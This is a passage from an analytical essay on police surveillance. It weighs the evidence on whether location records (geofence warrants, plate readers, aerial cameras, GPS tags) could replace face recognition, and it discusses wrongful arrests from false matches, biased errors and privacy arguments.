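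One investigation that the newspaper reconstructed used nearly everything the network could do. A detective looking for a man who had snatched a mobile phone sent Lagarde still images from a city camera. Lagarde used a clothing recognition tool to find earlier footage with better pictures of the man's face. Face recognition then produced a possible name. The detective found photographs on social media of a man with the same appearance and tattoos, and police obtained an arrest warrant. Lagarde added the man to the watchlist, and a few days later the cameras recognised him in the French Quarter. Police arrested him, and he pleaded guilty to theft.

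In this case, tracking by clothing produced the image used for face identification, which then produced the name used for live face recognition. It would be hard to separate the face search from the location search in this investigation. In their report, the police wrote that Lagarde had helped identify the man, but they did not mention face recognition.

The city's police chief, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in April 2025 because they might have broken a city law. Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended* reports that police regained live access to the cameras that November, but not to the alerts. Police kept using face recognition during the pause. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, cites emails in which officers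 were still sending Lagarde photographs in November 2025 so that he could locate suspects.

Officers also asked for past footage of people who were already in custody. One wanted video of a man "prior to the robbery wearing a beige cross style bag". The police had already identified and found this man, and wanted to know where he had been and what he had been wearing. A phone company's records could have shown only where he had been.

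### Tracking people by clothing and build

The officer's request mentions a bag, and software can search for a bag as well as a face. The New Orleans Police Department's draft policy calls this "characteristic tracking" and defines it to include a person's clothing, build, speed and path. *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, reports that Project NOLA's network can track clothing, cars and bicycles as well as faces.

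Such software typically detects each person in a video and labels their visible traits, so an operator can search hours of footage for, say, a tall man in a dark jacket with a beige bag. It returns the matching clips, and the operator uses their times and places to join them into a route. A man who leaves a shop at 4:52 could be on the next corner at 4:54, but a man in a similar jacket three miles away at 4:54 must be someone else. The Marshall Project notes that Veritone's Track can follow people whose faces are hidden by a mask or a bad camera angle, either of which is likely to make face recognition fail.

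Clothing is a much weaker identifier than a face, because thousands of people may own the same jacket and the wearer can take it off. Matching people by clothing therefore works best over a short period and across nearby cameras. Hom and colleagues left clothing and gait out of their video tests, so the low miss rates they found don't measure how often this kind of software confuses two people dressed alike.

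Under the draft policy, characteristic tracking should not "rely on or capture personally identifiable features". But the policy also lists it among the ways to locate an individual, and a route can lead police to someone's home, as with Baltimore's aerial footage. If a masked man takes off his mask at a bus stop on the way, police also get an image of his face.

Without face recognition, the same cameras might produce location records that are just as detailed over a short distance, which seriously complicates the argument for replacing face recognition with location tracking. Police could no longer recognise a person who changed clothes or came back a week later, unless they could connect the two appearances through a phone, a car or an address.

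## Does either method solve more crimes?

Police solve many crimes without face recognition or location searches, so an arrest in a case where they used one of these tools doesn't show that they needed it. The relevant figure is how many of the solved crimes would have stayed unsolved without the tool.

Nobody can directly observe how many more crimes police solve with a tool, because they can't investigate the same crime twice, once with the tool and once without. Researchers need a comparison group, such as similar crimes for which police didn't have the tool. They also need to know how often police tried the tool and it didn't help. The rapid growth in geofence warrants shows only that police searched more often, and the Midlothian robbery became a famous case only because the search worked.

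Most comparisons use the clearance rate. RTI International, a research institute, defines it as the share of known crimes that police solve, by arrest or by "exceptional means", which covers cases such as the death of a suspect. American police clear fewer than half of reported violent crimes. A crime can count as cleared even if the prosecution later fails, so the rate can overstate success.

Police in England and Wales could not identify a suspect in 74% of theft cases and 49% of robbery cases in 2022/23, according to *Impact Evaluation of the Acquisitive Crime Electronic Monitoring Project* (Sinclair and McAlonan, 2025).

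Tracking may also prevent crime by making people afraid of getting caught. That is a benefit, but a fall in crime doesn't show that police are better at solving the crimes that still happen.

### Did geofence warrants work?

In *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, filed in Chatrie's case, Stanford law professor Kerr (2026) writes that searches of Google's Location History "may have been mostly a dud". He had found surprisingly few prosecutions that seemed to involve warrants for these searches, given how many Google received. He attributes this to offenders generally not having taken all the steps needed to turn on Location History on a phone registered to them.

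Kerr quotes an email from Richard Salgado, who helped create Google's policy on geofence warrants and carried it out as the company's director of law enforcement and information security. Salgado thought the warrants were little more than "investigative lottery tickets". Police abandoned many of them before the third step, when Google would have named someone, and success stories were rare.

Salgado was in a good position to know, but he gives no figures, and Kerr warns that none of this is in the court record. Google may not always have learned how an investigation ended, and police who abandoned a warrant may have found the offender in some other way. Prosecutions are also an imperfect guide, because a defendant who pleads guilty early may leave no published decision that mentions the warrant.

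A low success rate also suited Kerr's legal argument. He argued that obtaining the records was not a search under the Fourth Amendment, partly because Location History had not greatly increased the power of the police. But he admits that the low rate could also have helped Chatrie, who might have argued that police had too little chance of finding the robber to justify a warrant.

If Kerr and Salgado are right, geofence warrants rarely identified offenders even when Google still held the location histories of hundreds of millions of people. That would be a serious problem for the argument that location tracking could replace face recognition, which depends on most offenders leaving a record that police can find.

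### The planes over Baltimore

Baltimore's aerial cameras could track people who carried no phone. From May to October 2020, planes filmed the city in daylight to help police investigate murders, non-fatal shootings, armed robberies and carjackings. In a summary of its preliminary findings on the programme, the research organisation RAND (2021) explains that analysts followed suspects to and from the scene until the suspects passed a street camera or plate reader that could help identify them.

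The Daily Herald reported the police department's figures for the first three months. Of the 778 crimes of these four kinds, 181 happened during flight hours and 96 happened in areas the planes were covering. Analysts examined the images for 81 crimes, and police provisionally closed 17 of these cases (21%) with an arrest, compared with 113 of the other 697 (16%). At the lower rate, police would have closed about 13 of the 81 cases, four fewer than they did. CBS News' *Baltimore Police Department Releases Preliminary Report On Aerial Surveillance Program* later reported closure rates of 24% for the 107 cases with aerial evidence and 18% for those without.

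These comparisons aren't very informative. Almost 600 of the 697 crimes in the first comparison group happened when no plane was flying, and many of those must have happened at night. A daytime robbery may have more witnesses and better footage from ordinary cameras, so police might have solved more of the daytime crimes even without the plane.

RAND made a better comparison by leaving out crimes that police solved within a day, since many of these end in an arrest at or near the scene and don't call for special tools. Among the remaining crimes, the clearance rate was 7 percentage points higher for cases with aerial evidence than for similar cases without it. The difference was statistically significant, and RAND estimated that the planes may have helped police solve 11 additional serious crimes in six months.

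The result is encouraging but preliminary, and RAND drew no conclusion about the programme as a whole. Offenders might have waited until dark, for instance, or work on the aerial cases might have taken detectives away from other investigations. Arnold Ventures also paid for both the planes and the research.

The planes provided evidence for only 10% of the crimes they were meant to help with. They flew only by day, and the city never had more than two of the three planned aircraft. A larger fleet would probably have covered more crimes, but it would face considerable legal obstacles. The Policing Project's *Civil Rights & Civil Liberties Audit of Baltimore's Aerial Investigation Research (AIR) Program* notes that a federal appeals court later held that the programme violated the Fourth Amendment.

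Baltimore's results don't show what tracking can achieve by itself, because RAND's estimate combines the effects of the planes with those of the cameras and plate readers on the ground.

Plate readers need to be tested separately from face recognition. Flock's figure that 70% of crime involves a vehicle gives a rough idea of how often there might be a plate to find, but it doesn't measure how often a camera records the plate or how often police would have failed without it. A plate reader may also lead police to a stolen car after the thief has abandoned it, so the owner gets the car back but the theft remains unsolved. A fair study would compare the change in a city's clearance rates after it installed plate readers with the change over the same period in similar cities without them.

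### Matching tagged offenders to crimes

England and Wales have come closer to testing the replacement argument directly. Since April 2021, many people leaving prison after a sentence for burglary, robbery or certain other thefts have had to wear a satellite tag for up to a year. The scheme began in six police areas and expanded to 19 that September, covering about half the population. Government staff compare the wearers' movements with crimes reported to police.

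Tagging is a favourable case for location tracking in several ways. Wearers can't leave a tag at home as they could a phone, and staff know who is wearing each one. The wearers are also unusually likely to commit the crimes in question. Half of the adults whom the courts or police dealt with for theft in 2021/22 reoffended within a year.

Police send the Ministry of Justice the place and time of reported burglaries, robberies, vehicle thefts and thefts from a person. Software looks for any tag that recorded two consecutive positions within 100 metres of the crime. Victims may not know when a crime happened, so police can specify a period of up to 12 hours, to which the software adds ten minutes. Staff check the matches and send police a "proximity alert" about anyone who seems to have been nearby.

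Sinclair and McAlonan give the results from April 2021 to December 2024:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Crimes searched | 1,204,761 |
| Automated matches | 68,474 |
| Proximity alerts | 31,963 |
| Charges or summonses | 237 |
| Convictions | 163 |

Fewer than one alert in a hundred led to a charge or a summons to court. The 237 charges and summonses involved only about 138 people, and the resulting convictions made up less than 1% of all convictions for these crimes in the participating areas.

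Police submitted crimes regardless of who might have committed them, and people without tags probably committed the great majority of the 1.2 million that the tags did not help solve. A fair success rate would count only crimes committed by people wearing a working tag. Nobody knows how many of those there were, because many offenders were never identified.

The number of convictions may also overstate what the tags achieved. Sinclair and McAlonan couldn't tell how many of these people the courts would have convicted on other evidence. They learned that some police forces had credited the scheme with prosecutions of people who weren't in it. *Process Evaluation of the Acquisitive Crime Electronic Monitoring Project* (Yates, McAlonan and Omoruyi, 2025) describes a check of almost 500 tagging orders in early 2024. The check found 14 charges or summonses involving people whose movements staff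 had matched to crimes, and seven of these people had been reconvicted by that May.

A smaller London scheme had similar results. *GPS Knife Crime Tagging Final Evaluation Report* (Read, Charleton and Duckworth, 2024) covers 881 people who wore tags after imprisonment for knife-related offences. Police uploaded details of many crimes to the matching system, but it produced few matches and led to only two additional prosecutions.

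These schemes tracked only a small group, while the replacement argument is about tracking everyone. Tracking everyone would certainly locate more offenders near their crimes, but also far more innocent people. The software found about 57 matches for every 1,000 crimes searched. Suppose 2,000 of the roughly 30 million people in the participating areas were wearing tags at any one time. If everyone else were near crimes as often as the wearers, searching everyone would find about 850 people for each crime. Even if they were near crimes only a tenth as often, it would find about 85.

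This calculation is rough. Police could shorten the list considerably if they knew exactly when a robbery happened, and they could also compare several linked crimes. But for an ordinary burglary that happened sometime between breakfast and dinner, complete tracking might give police more names than they could reasonably investigate.

### Fewer arrests and less reoffending

The tags may have been more useful for ruling people out. Sinclair and McAlonan estimate that by March 2024 the scheme had reduced arrests for theft and robbery by about 16,000, or about 16%. Officers told researchers that the tags made it easier to dismiss suspects. If a burglar's tag shows that he was across town at the time of a break-in, police needn't arrest him merely because he has done something similar before.

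Sinclair and McAlonan reached this estimate by comparing the change in arrests in the participating areas with the change elsewhere. The method assumes that arrests would otherwise have followed the same trend in both, but the trends were not quite parallel beforehand. The comparison also started in 2020/21, when the pandemic disrupted crime and policing.

Another reason to doubt the estimate of 16,000 avoided arrests is that it covers a group with about 3,360 completed tagging orders, which implies nearly five avoided arrests per order. That seems a lot for a scheme that produced so few charges, although it could happen if police regularly suspected the same people, or if an alert about one person saved them from arresting several others. *Electronic monitoring* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, repeats the figure without these doubts.

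The evidence that tagging reduced reoffending is stronger. Sinclair and McAlonan compared 500 tagged men with 1,208 similar men released into areas outside the scheme. Within a year, 26.2% of the tagged men had committed a proven offence, compared with 33.2% of the others. Tags should make offences easier to prove, which would narrow this gap, so it is hard to explain the result by saying that the tagged men got away with more. The two groups may still have differed in ways the data didn't capture.

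Read and colleagues also found less reoffending among tagged people in London. Over two years, 54% of them reoffended, compared with 59% of a matched group. But the matched group had left prison earlier, so the pandemic may have affected the two groups differently.

The UK government cites the seven-point fall in a press release, and it may be the best argument for the tags. But it is evidence of preventing crimes rather than solving them, and it doesn't show that matching the tags to crimes prevented the offences. Wearing a tag and having a probation officer who could see their movements may have been enough to deter people. Read and colleagues studied people in London who said the tag had made them less likely to offend. When asked why, about 48% agreed that it reminded them they were being monitored, but only 20% agreed that they had worried about getting caught.

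Ordinary phone records would probably prevent less crime than ankle tags. A tag wearer feels the device and knows that the authorities are following him in particular, while someone with a phone may never think about its location records.

### What arrests tell us about face recognition

Face recognition needs the same kind of comparison. The New Orleans network helped police make dozens of arrests over about two years, but that figure doesn't show how many of those arrests police would have made anyway. They might have found some of the suspects at a relative's house or during a traffic stop.

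Live alerts also mostly find people whose names police already know. Arresting a man police have wanted for months may let them close the case, and it matters to his victims, but it isn't evidence that face recognition can replace or outperform a reverse search. Totals of faces scanned, alerts and arrests from live deployments in cities such as London aren't evidence of that either. Even a system with very few false alerts could add little if police would soon have found the same people by other means.

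The New Orleans phone theft is better evidence, because police began with an image of an unknown thief. But face recognition was only one of the tools they used, and we can't infer from one success how often similar searches fail.

A useful study would include every crime for which police had an unknown suspect's face on camera, even if a face search produced no useful leads. It would compare clearance rates for similar crimes with and without a face search. Ideally, researchers would choose at random which cases got a search, because detectives might otherwise pick those with the best images, which would be easier to solve anyway.

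Face recognition did not really stop in New Orleans when the live alerts were paused, because officers kept sending photographs to Project NOLA. If it had stopped, the pause might have provided a natural experiment, in which researchers could have compared the change in the city's clearance rate with the trend in similar cities.

### When police already have a name

Even a perfect method of identification would leave many crimes unsolved. *The police response to burglary, robbery and other acquisitive crime*, a report by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, found that forces too often miss opportunities when someone first reports a crime. If nobody collects the footage from a burgled shop before the system records over it, police will have no face to search for. In American shooting cases, RTI International points to a shortage of victims and witnesses willing to cooperate.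 A face match or a phone record might give detectives a suspect, but they may still need a witness to prove who fired.

Electronic tagging shows that identifying a person who breaks the rules does not always lead to enforcement. If a tagged person breaks a curfew, the authorities know who did it and when. Yet the National Audit Office found that they don't know how many breaches lead to enforcement. Tags in England and Wales produce between 530,000 and 3 million alerts a year, and staff have to review them all. Only 10% to 50% lead to a file for the police, probation service or another authority. Most of these files have no recorded outcome, and nearly half of the recorded outcomes are "no further action".

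Police and probation staff told the National Audit Office that they often lacked the capacity to respond promptly. Police also complained that when they brought people back to court for breaking bail conditions, judges frequently reimposed the same conditions. The auditors couldn't check how often this happened, because the courts don't routinely analyse the data. Many breaches are minor, so one shouldn't expect an arrest for each. But judging by the figures, more alerts probably won't lead to much more enforcement unless someone has time to deal with them.

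Even the tracking had gaps. In March 2026, officials were reviewing about 8,900 cases in which someone had an active tagging order but no recorded tag, which was 24% of everyone who was supposed to wear one. Some of these were errors in the records. But if the authorities can't reliably track people whom a court has ordered to wear a tag, they are unlikely to have usable records of almost everyone else.

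The evidence gives little support to the claim that location records could replace face recognition. Geofence warrants apparently rarely succeeded, and matching the locations of electronic tags to reported crimes produced few convictions, even though the wearers were at high risk of reoffending. None of these evaluations compared the two methods on the same crimes, so they can't show that face recognition does better.

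Using several methods together has somewhat more support. In Baltimore, aerial tracking seems to have helped police solve a few more serious crimes, but they often needed cameras or plate readers on the ground to help identify the people it followed. For a shop theft with a clear image of the thief's face, a face search still seems more promising than a list of nearby phones, though the arrest counts from New Orleans don't show how many such thefts it would solve.

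## Who is wrongly suspected, and can one method correct the other?

On the afternoon of 10 February 2025, a woman cleaning an apartment building in Manhattan saw a man in a hallway mirror, staring at her and exposing himself. She screamed and he ran away. She had often seen him delivering packages for Amazon in the area, and she described him as about 5 feet 6 inches tall and about 160 pounds. In April, police arrested Trevis Williams, who is 6 feet 2 inches tall and weighed 230 pounds.

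According to a New York Times article (2025), an investigator took a still from surveillance footage and searched for similar faces. Williams was in the gallery because police had photographed him a week before the crime, after arresting him for assault in a case that was later dismissed. The Legal Aid Society's *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), a letter from the public defenders who represented him, adds that the department's face recognition section had found no match. A few hours later, a different unit, in the Intelligence Division, produced a possible match. Legal Aid does not know whether that unit had searched other photographs or changed something to get a result.

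The examiner warned in the report that Williams was only a "possible match" and that this was not enough for an arrest. Detectives then showed the woman photographs of six Black men with dreadlocks and facial hair, and she picked Williams. On 21 April, police caught him entering the subway through an exit gate and found that detectives wanted to question him. He told them he had started delivering for Amazon only that month and had a job in Connecticut at the time of the crime. A detective asked what would happen if he pulled the employment records, and Williams told him to go ahead. Police charged him the next day, and he spent more than two days in jail.

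Police never asked Amazon who had been delivering to the building, though an Amazon spokeswoman said the company would have cooperated. Williams's lawyers obtained his phone records, which placed him in Brooklyn, about 12 miles away. Prosecutors dropped the case in July, before the lawyers could present the records in court. Williams told Cranmore (2025, *Man's wrongful arrest puts NYPD's use of facial recognition tech under scrutiny*) that by then his application to become a correctional officer had stalled. The woman had felt calmer after the arrest, until The New York Times told her that prosecutors had dropped the charges.

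### Why the witness agreed with the software

The New York police say they never arrest anyone on a face match alone, and that the woman's identification gave them the evidence to charge Williams. But it added much less to the face match than it seemed to.

Suppose police suspect a man because they found his fingerprint on a door. If he is innocent, there is no reason to expect him to look like the offender, so a witness who is guessing will pick him from a line-up of six photographs about one time in six. If she does pick him, police have learned something new. A face search, however, selects people because they look like the offender. An innocent man it selects may well be the best likeness in the line-up, and a witness with a good memory may be especially likely to choose him.

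The other photographs in the lineup can make this worse. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), filed for another man whom police arrested after a false match, points out that police choose these "fillers" to resemble the suspect, so the fillers usually look less like the real offender than the suspect does. A lawyer for the ACLU in Michigan called the result a "rigged lineup". Photographs of faces also give a witness little chance to notice that the suspect is eight inches taller than the offender.

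A visual check by an examiner or detective has the same weakness. According to the Florida complaint, even professional examiners made errors about 30% of the time, on average, in simulated tasks.

### The known cases

Detroit police made a similar mistake with Robert Williams, who has no connection to the New York case. In January 2020 they arrested him at home, in front of his wife and young daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that software had matched grainy footage of the thief to an old driving licence photograph. Police held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the charges. He sued, and in June 2024 the city agreed to new rules on face searches and line-ups, training for officers, and disclosure to defence lawyers. A federal court can enforce the settlement for four years. Williams had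 wanted the police to stop using face recognition, but they refused.

*More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* (Yu and Wessler, April 2026) lists 14 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after false matches. Witnesses had picked at least seven of them from tainted line-ups. By June, the Florida complaint counted 15, and two more cases have since come to light, bringing the total to at least 17. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a supermarket manager in Jacksonville whom deputies wrongly accused of trying to entice a 13-year-old girl online. *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (ID Tech, 2026) reports that police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 for a cheque fraud at a Kentucky bank he had not visited.

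The true number is probably higher. The Washington Post found that police seldom disclose their use of face recognition, according to a summary in the AI Incident Database, so some people may never learn why police suspected them. Legal Aid knows of other cases in New York, including that of a man who spent more than a month in custody on an attempted murder charge.

None of this gives an error rate. The New York police run thousands of face searches a year but don't count how many succeed or fail. FACES, a system that many Florida agencies share, handles more than 8,000 searches a month. The seventeen known wrongful arrests are few compared with those numbers, but most searches probably don't lead to an arrest, and nobody has counted how many of the arrests were wrong.

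### Innocent people in the location records

In March 2019, Zachary McCoy went for a bicycle ride in Gainesville, Florida, and recorded it with a fitness app. Engadget's *Google location data led police to investigate an innocent cyclist* (2020) reports that he passed a burgled house three times in an hour. Police obtained a geofence warrant for the area, and his repeated passes stood out in the anonymous data. The following January, Google told him it would give his data to the police. Techdirt's *Florida PD's Reverse Warrant Leads To Innocent Man Being Targeted* notes that he had seven days to go to court to stop it. His lawyer told The Markup, in *What Are Geofence Warrants?* (2020), that nothing else tied him to the burglary.

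McCoy's location record was accurate, so a more precise phone would not have helped him. The mistake would have been to infer from his presence nearby that he was the burglar, and people who live near a crime are more at risk of that mistake than people who live across town. But Google warned McCoy before police learned his name, an advantage Trevis Williams did not have.

A location record can also point to someone who was never there. The Arizona man, for example, spent six days in jail because another man was using a phone logged in to his account. Plate readers produce similar errors when they misread a number, or when they read it correctly but the list of wanted cars is wrong.

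Using news reports and court records, the Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that campaigns for civil liberties, found at least 27 cases of plate-reader errors since 2018, most of them since 2023. In nearly two-thirds of these cases, officers pointed guns at innocent people before realising the mistake. In CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong*, one driver said officers held him and his brother at gunpoint in 2018 because a reader had flagged their car as stolen. *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops* (Hoggard, 2026) reports that in July 2026 police in Minnesota surrounded a journalist who was test-driving a Range Rover.

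Some of the worst errors came from officers rather than cameras. *Enduring Indignity* (Unruh, 2026), a summary of the Institute for Justice's findings, describes two cases in which officers mistook a driver's car for one at a crime scene. One driver spent 13 days in jail and the other nearly a month.

Hughes (2026), in *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras*, calculates that if Flock's readers scan 20 billion vehicles a month with 99% accuracy, they make 200 million mistakes. A misreading usually does no harm unless the wrong number belongs to a car police are looking for. But even if that were true of only one misreading in 10,000, there would be 20,000 false alerts a month, which is why an officer should compare the photograph with the plate before stopping anyone.

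The 27 plate cases and 17 face cases do not show that plate readers are more dangerous, because the Institute for Justice counted stops as well as arrests, and plate scans vastly outnumber face searches. The harms also differ. A false plate alert can lead police to stop a driver at gunpoint within minutes, whereas a false face match may lead to an arrest months later and hundreds of miles away.

### What happens when police combine them

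The two methods make different kinds of mistake, so one should often be able to correct the other. A face search can return a lookalike who lives far away, and a location search can return a neighbour who looks nothing like the offender, but few innocent people will both look like the offender and live nearby.

Suppose a face search returns six wrong lookalikes, and one resident in 10,000 was near the scene at the time. If looking like the offender has nothing to do with being nearby, then:

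Expected wrong candidates who were also nearby = 6 × 1/10,000 = 0.0006

In a city of a million people, the location search alone would leave about 100 people, and the face search alone would leave the six lookalikes and perhaps the offender. Using both would leave an innocent suspect in about one search in 1,700.

Police who insist on a match in both searches will accuse fewer innocent people, but they will also miss more offenders, because the offender must appear in both. If 60% of offenders are in the gallery and 70% carry a phone that police can trace, the combination will find only about 42% of them, assuming again that the two facts are independent.

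The figure of 0.0006 also depends heavily on the assumption that the lookalikes are no more likely than other city residents to have been near the scene. Police galleries often consist of mugshots, so if officers make many arrests in one neighbourhood, many people in the gallery will live there. If the next crime happens there too, the lookalikes are much more likely to have been nearby. Suppose all six live there and one local resident in 100 was near the scene. The expected number of innocent people who match in both searches is then 0.06, a hundred times higher.

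Plate readers can strengthen this link if police put most of them in the same neighbourhood. Its residents will then leave many records close to crime scenes just by driving to work, while a lookalike from a district without readers may leave none. The results of the second search therefore depend partly on where police had already placed readers.

Even small probabilities matter when police search often. If police ran 8,000 searches a month, each returning six wrong faces, and checked where all of those people had been, about five innocent people a month would match on both face and location under the first assumption, and 480 under the second. Each would be in a worse position than someone with a single false match, because two apparently separate methods would point to them.

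### Unequal errors and unequal exposure

Yu and Wessler write that multiple studies have found higher false match rates for people of colour, women, younger people and the elderly. A 2012 study of the FACES database, which the Florida complaint cites, found lower accuracy for people of colour, women and people aged 18 to 30. Its figures are old and may not apply to current software, and lower accuracy can mean more missed matches as well as more false ones. So there is good reason to expect unequal errors, but the size of the difference will depend on the algorithm and images each police force uses.

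Most of the people on Yu and Wessler's list are Black. This is worrying, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from the software. Police may search for Black suspects more often, have more photographs of Black people to search, or be less willing to believe a Black suspect's denial.

Even software with the same false match rate for everyone could put some groups at greater risk. Suppose two groups are the same size, but police have arrested members of one group three times as often, so three times as many of its innocent members are in the gallery. The area where that group lives also has twice as many cameras, which lead to twice as many searches for offenders who look like its members. An average innocent member of that group would then be six times as likely to be falsely matched.

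There is some evidence of this in New York. Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project told Cranmore that bias in who gets arrested will make face recognition disproportionately target Black, Latino and Asian people. The Legal Aid letter cites 2022 research by Amnesty International, which found that the technology reinforced discriminatory stop-and-frisk policing. The Project and Amnesty both campaign against police face recognition, and neither statement gives the size of the effect. But Trevis Williams's case shows how it can happen, since an arrest that led to no conviction exposed him to a false match a week later.

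A more accurate algorithm would reduce false matches but wouldn't change who is in the gallery or where the cameras are. Replacing face recognition with plate readers might not help either if police put the readers in the same places.

### Would universal tracking protect the innocent?

Trevis Williams's phone records suggest an argument for tracking everyone. If a record always showed where people had been, a false match should be easy to disprove. Someone who was at home alone when a crime happened may have no witness, and a phone record may be the only evidence in their favour.

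Officers in England and Wales said satellite tags made it easier to dismiss suspects, which offers some support for using location data to clear people. But staff there routinely compare the wearers' movements with reported crimes. In several of the face recognition cases, evidence that could have cleared the suspect existed, but police either didn't look for it or didn't use it.

Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Yu and Wessler report that her social media posts from the time were tagged with locations in Oklahoma, but detectives did not try to find out whether she could have been in Maryland. Osorio also had an alibi. According to an entry in the AI Incident Database's *People misidentified by facial recognition systems* that appears to describe his case, he spent more than two weeks in jail,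 and prosecutors dismissed the charges after he proved he had been working in Nebraska.

Robert Dillon's case is more troubling, because his complaint says that the police did check location records. In November 2023, a man tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. A face search produced what a sergeant called a "93% match" to Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away. The detective asked for plate-reader records of Dillon's two vehicles, and no reader in the county had recorded either of them on the day of the crime, the day before or the day after. He then applied for an arrest warrant without telling the judge about this result. These are allegations in a lawsuit, and the plate search alone was weak evidence that Dillon was elsewhere, since he could have come in another car. But the restaurant manager had described the suspect as a regular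 customer, which made a man who lived so far away a very unlikely candidate.

Police and suspects also have unequal access to the records. Police can seek a warrant and wait for the results before they arrest anyone. A suspect often learns that he needs an alibi only when he is in a cell without his phone, and he may need a lawyer to request the records and an expert to interpret them. Trevis Williams's lawyers analysed his records only after he had spent those two days in jail.

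Deleting location records quickly protects people's privacy, but it can also erase the proof that someone was elsewhere. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams about a year and a half after the frauds, and Dillon nine months after the incident at the restaurant. Under Google's later default of deleting location history after three months, both would have lost their records from those dates unless they had chosen to keep them. To protect every innocent person through tracking, a government would have to keep everyone's records for as long as police might bring charges.

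If nearly everyone leaves a location record, police may start to treat a missing one as suspicious. Suppose 20% of offenders switch off their phones during a crime, and 2% of innocent people have theirs off at the same time. A missing record would then be ten times as common among offenders. But in a city of a million, about 20,000 innocent people would have no record for that hour, so its absence would be very weak evidence against any one of them. A detective who already believes a face match might still give it too much weight.

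A phone in another place doesn't always clear its owner either, because the owner could have left it there on purpose. Police might therefore count a phone near the scene as evidence of guilt but give much less weight to a distant phone as evidence of innocence. There are reasons for treating the two differently, but doing so would make universal tracking better at creating suspects than at clearing them.

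An alibi check doesn't require bulk collection on anything like this scale. Once police have a name, they need only that person's whereabouts for perhaps an hour, and the records can be imprecise. To find one offender among the people on a street, police may need to know where phones were to within a few metres, but ordinary phone mast logs are enough to show that someone was 12 miles away. The phone company must have kept its logs, but nobody has to build a database that lets police search everyone's movements by place and time.

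Police often don't need location data. In the New York case, they could have compared Williams's height with the description, called his employer in Connecticut or asked Amazon about its drivers. His lawyer said that traditional police work could have solved the case.

### Rules that require corroboration

In Detroit and Indiana, according to The New York Times, police may not put someone identified by face recognition in a line-up unless other evidence, such as fingerprints, DNA or phone data, connects that person with the crime. The Detroit settlement also bars officers from seeking an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a line-up. New York has no such rule. If it had, detectives would have needed other evidence against Trevis Williams before showing the woman his photograph, and his phone records would have suggested he was innocent.

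Courts have been less consistent. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a false match and a line-up. The ACLU (2024) argued that a witness identification based solely on a face search is inherently suggestive, but the judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2025. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let Osorio's suit against a detective go ahead. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not decided whether he is liable.

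Corroboration rules require police to find evidence that supports a match, but don't necessarily require them to report evidence against it. A detective who looks hard enough may find some support, particularly if the suspect lives near the crime. In Dillon's case, a rule that required the detective to tell the judge about the plate-reader search might have done more good than a second witness. New Jersey's Supreme Court took a step in this direction in June 2026. According to EPIC's *Face Surveillance & Biometrics*, it held in *State v. Miles* that the state must disclose any use of face recognition in its investigation and explain how it used the technology to prosecute the defendant. That helps a defendant challenge a false match, but only after police have charged him.

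## If people are already tracked, does face recognition cost them any more privacy?

The location data that police obtained in Midlothian showed Mr Green's visit to a hospital, and probably enough of his other movements to identify him. If police had instead compared a clear picture of the robber's face with mugshots, they would have had a list of similar faces and perhaps one correct name, but would have learned nothing about anyone's visit to a hospital.

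The contrast in how much the two methods record is the best case for the nothing-left-to-lose argument. Google's Location History could record a phone's location more than 260,000 times a year, including at home, at the doctor's and at meetings. A search for a face from a crime scene places one person there at one time. If a company already holds a year of that person's movements, the search adds very little to what others can find out. Even someone who disapproves of the tracking can argue that it has already happened, and that the extra loss of privacy is too small to justify leaving a robbery unsolved.

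She may well be right about people who carry a tracked phone everywhere and whose faces police search for only once. But the argument is meant to cover many other people and many other uses of face recognition.

### Where to start counting

Suppose a landlord has hidden a camera in a tenant's kitchen. Already seeing most of what she does doesn't justify his adding a second camera in the hall. Even if the second camera shows him little that is new, she had a right not to be watched by either one.

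In *Driving to the Panopticon*, an article about electronic road systems, the philosopher Reiman (1995) distinguishes having privacy from having a right to it. A person can lose privacy when others violate that right, but still have the right. So if companies or governments were wrong to store everyone's movements, people have a right to more privacy than they have left.

Measuring each new intrusion against the privacy people have now also makes it look smaller. Suppose ten measures each take away a tenth of the privacy that people still have. The first takes 10% of the original amount and the tenth takes less than 4%, but together they take about 65%. Companies could also use each other's systems as an excuse. Flock's chief executive defends plate readers by pointing to phones, and a company that sells phone data could point to plate readers.

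The best answer is that a police chief has to make decisions given the tracking that already exists. Banning face recognition would leave phone records in place, so it would harm victims of unsolved robberies while giving tracked people almost no privacy back. Some of the tracking is also legitimate, since a phone company needs to know which mast a phone is near to deliver a call.

That answer works only while the tracking lasts. In 2019, a city could have defended face recognition by saying that Google already knew where many of its residents were. Google has since removed those records from its servers, but the city would still have its cameras. People who are already tracked may lose less privacy to a face search today, but that is a poor reason to build a face recognition system that could outlast the tracking.

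### Which records a face can connect

*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest tells guests at a party that the first person who ever confessed to him admitted to a murder. Later a man greets the priest and mentions that he was the first person to confess to him. Neither remark alone identifies the murderer, but anyone who hears both knows it is this man.

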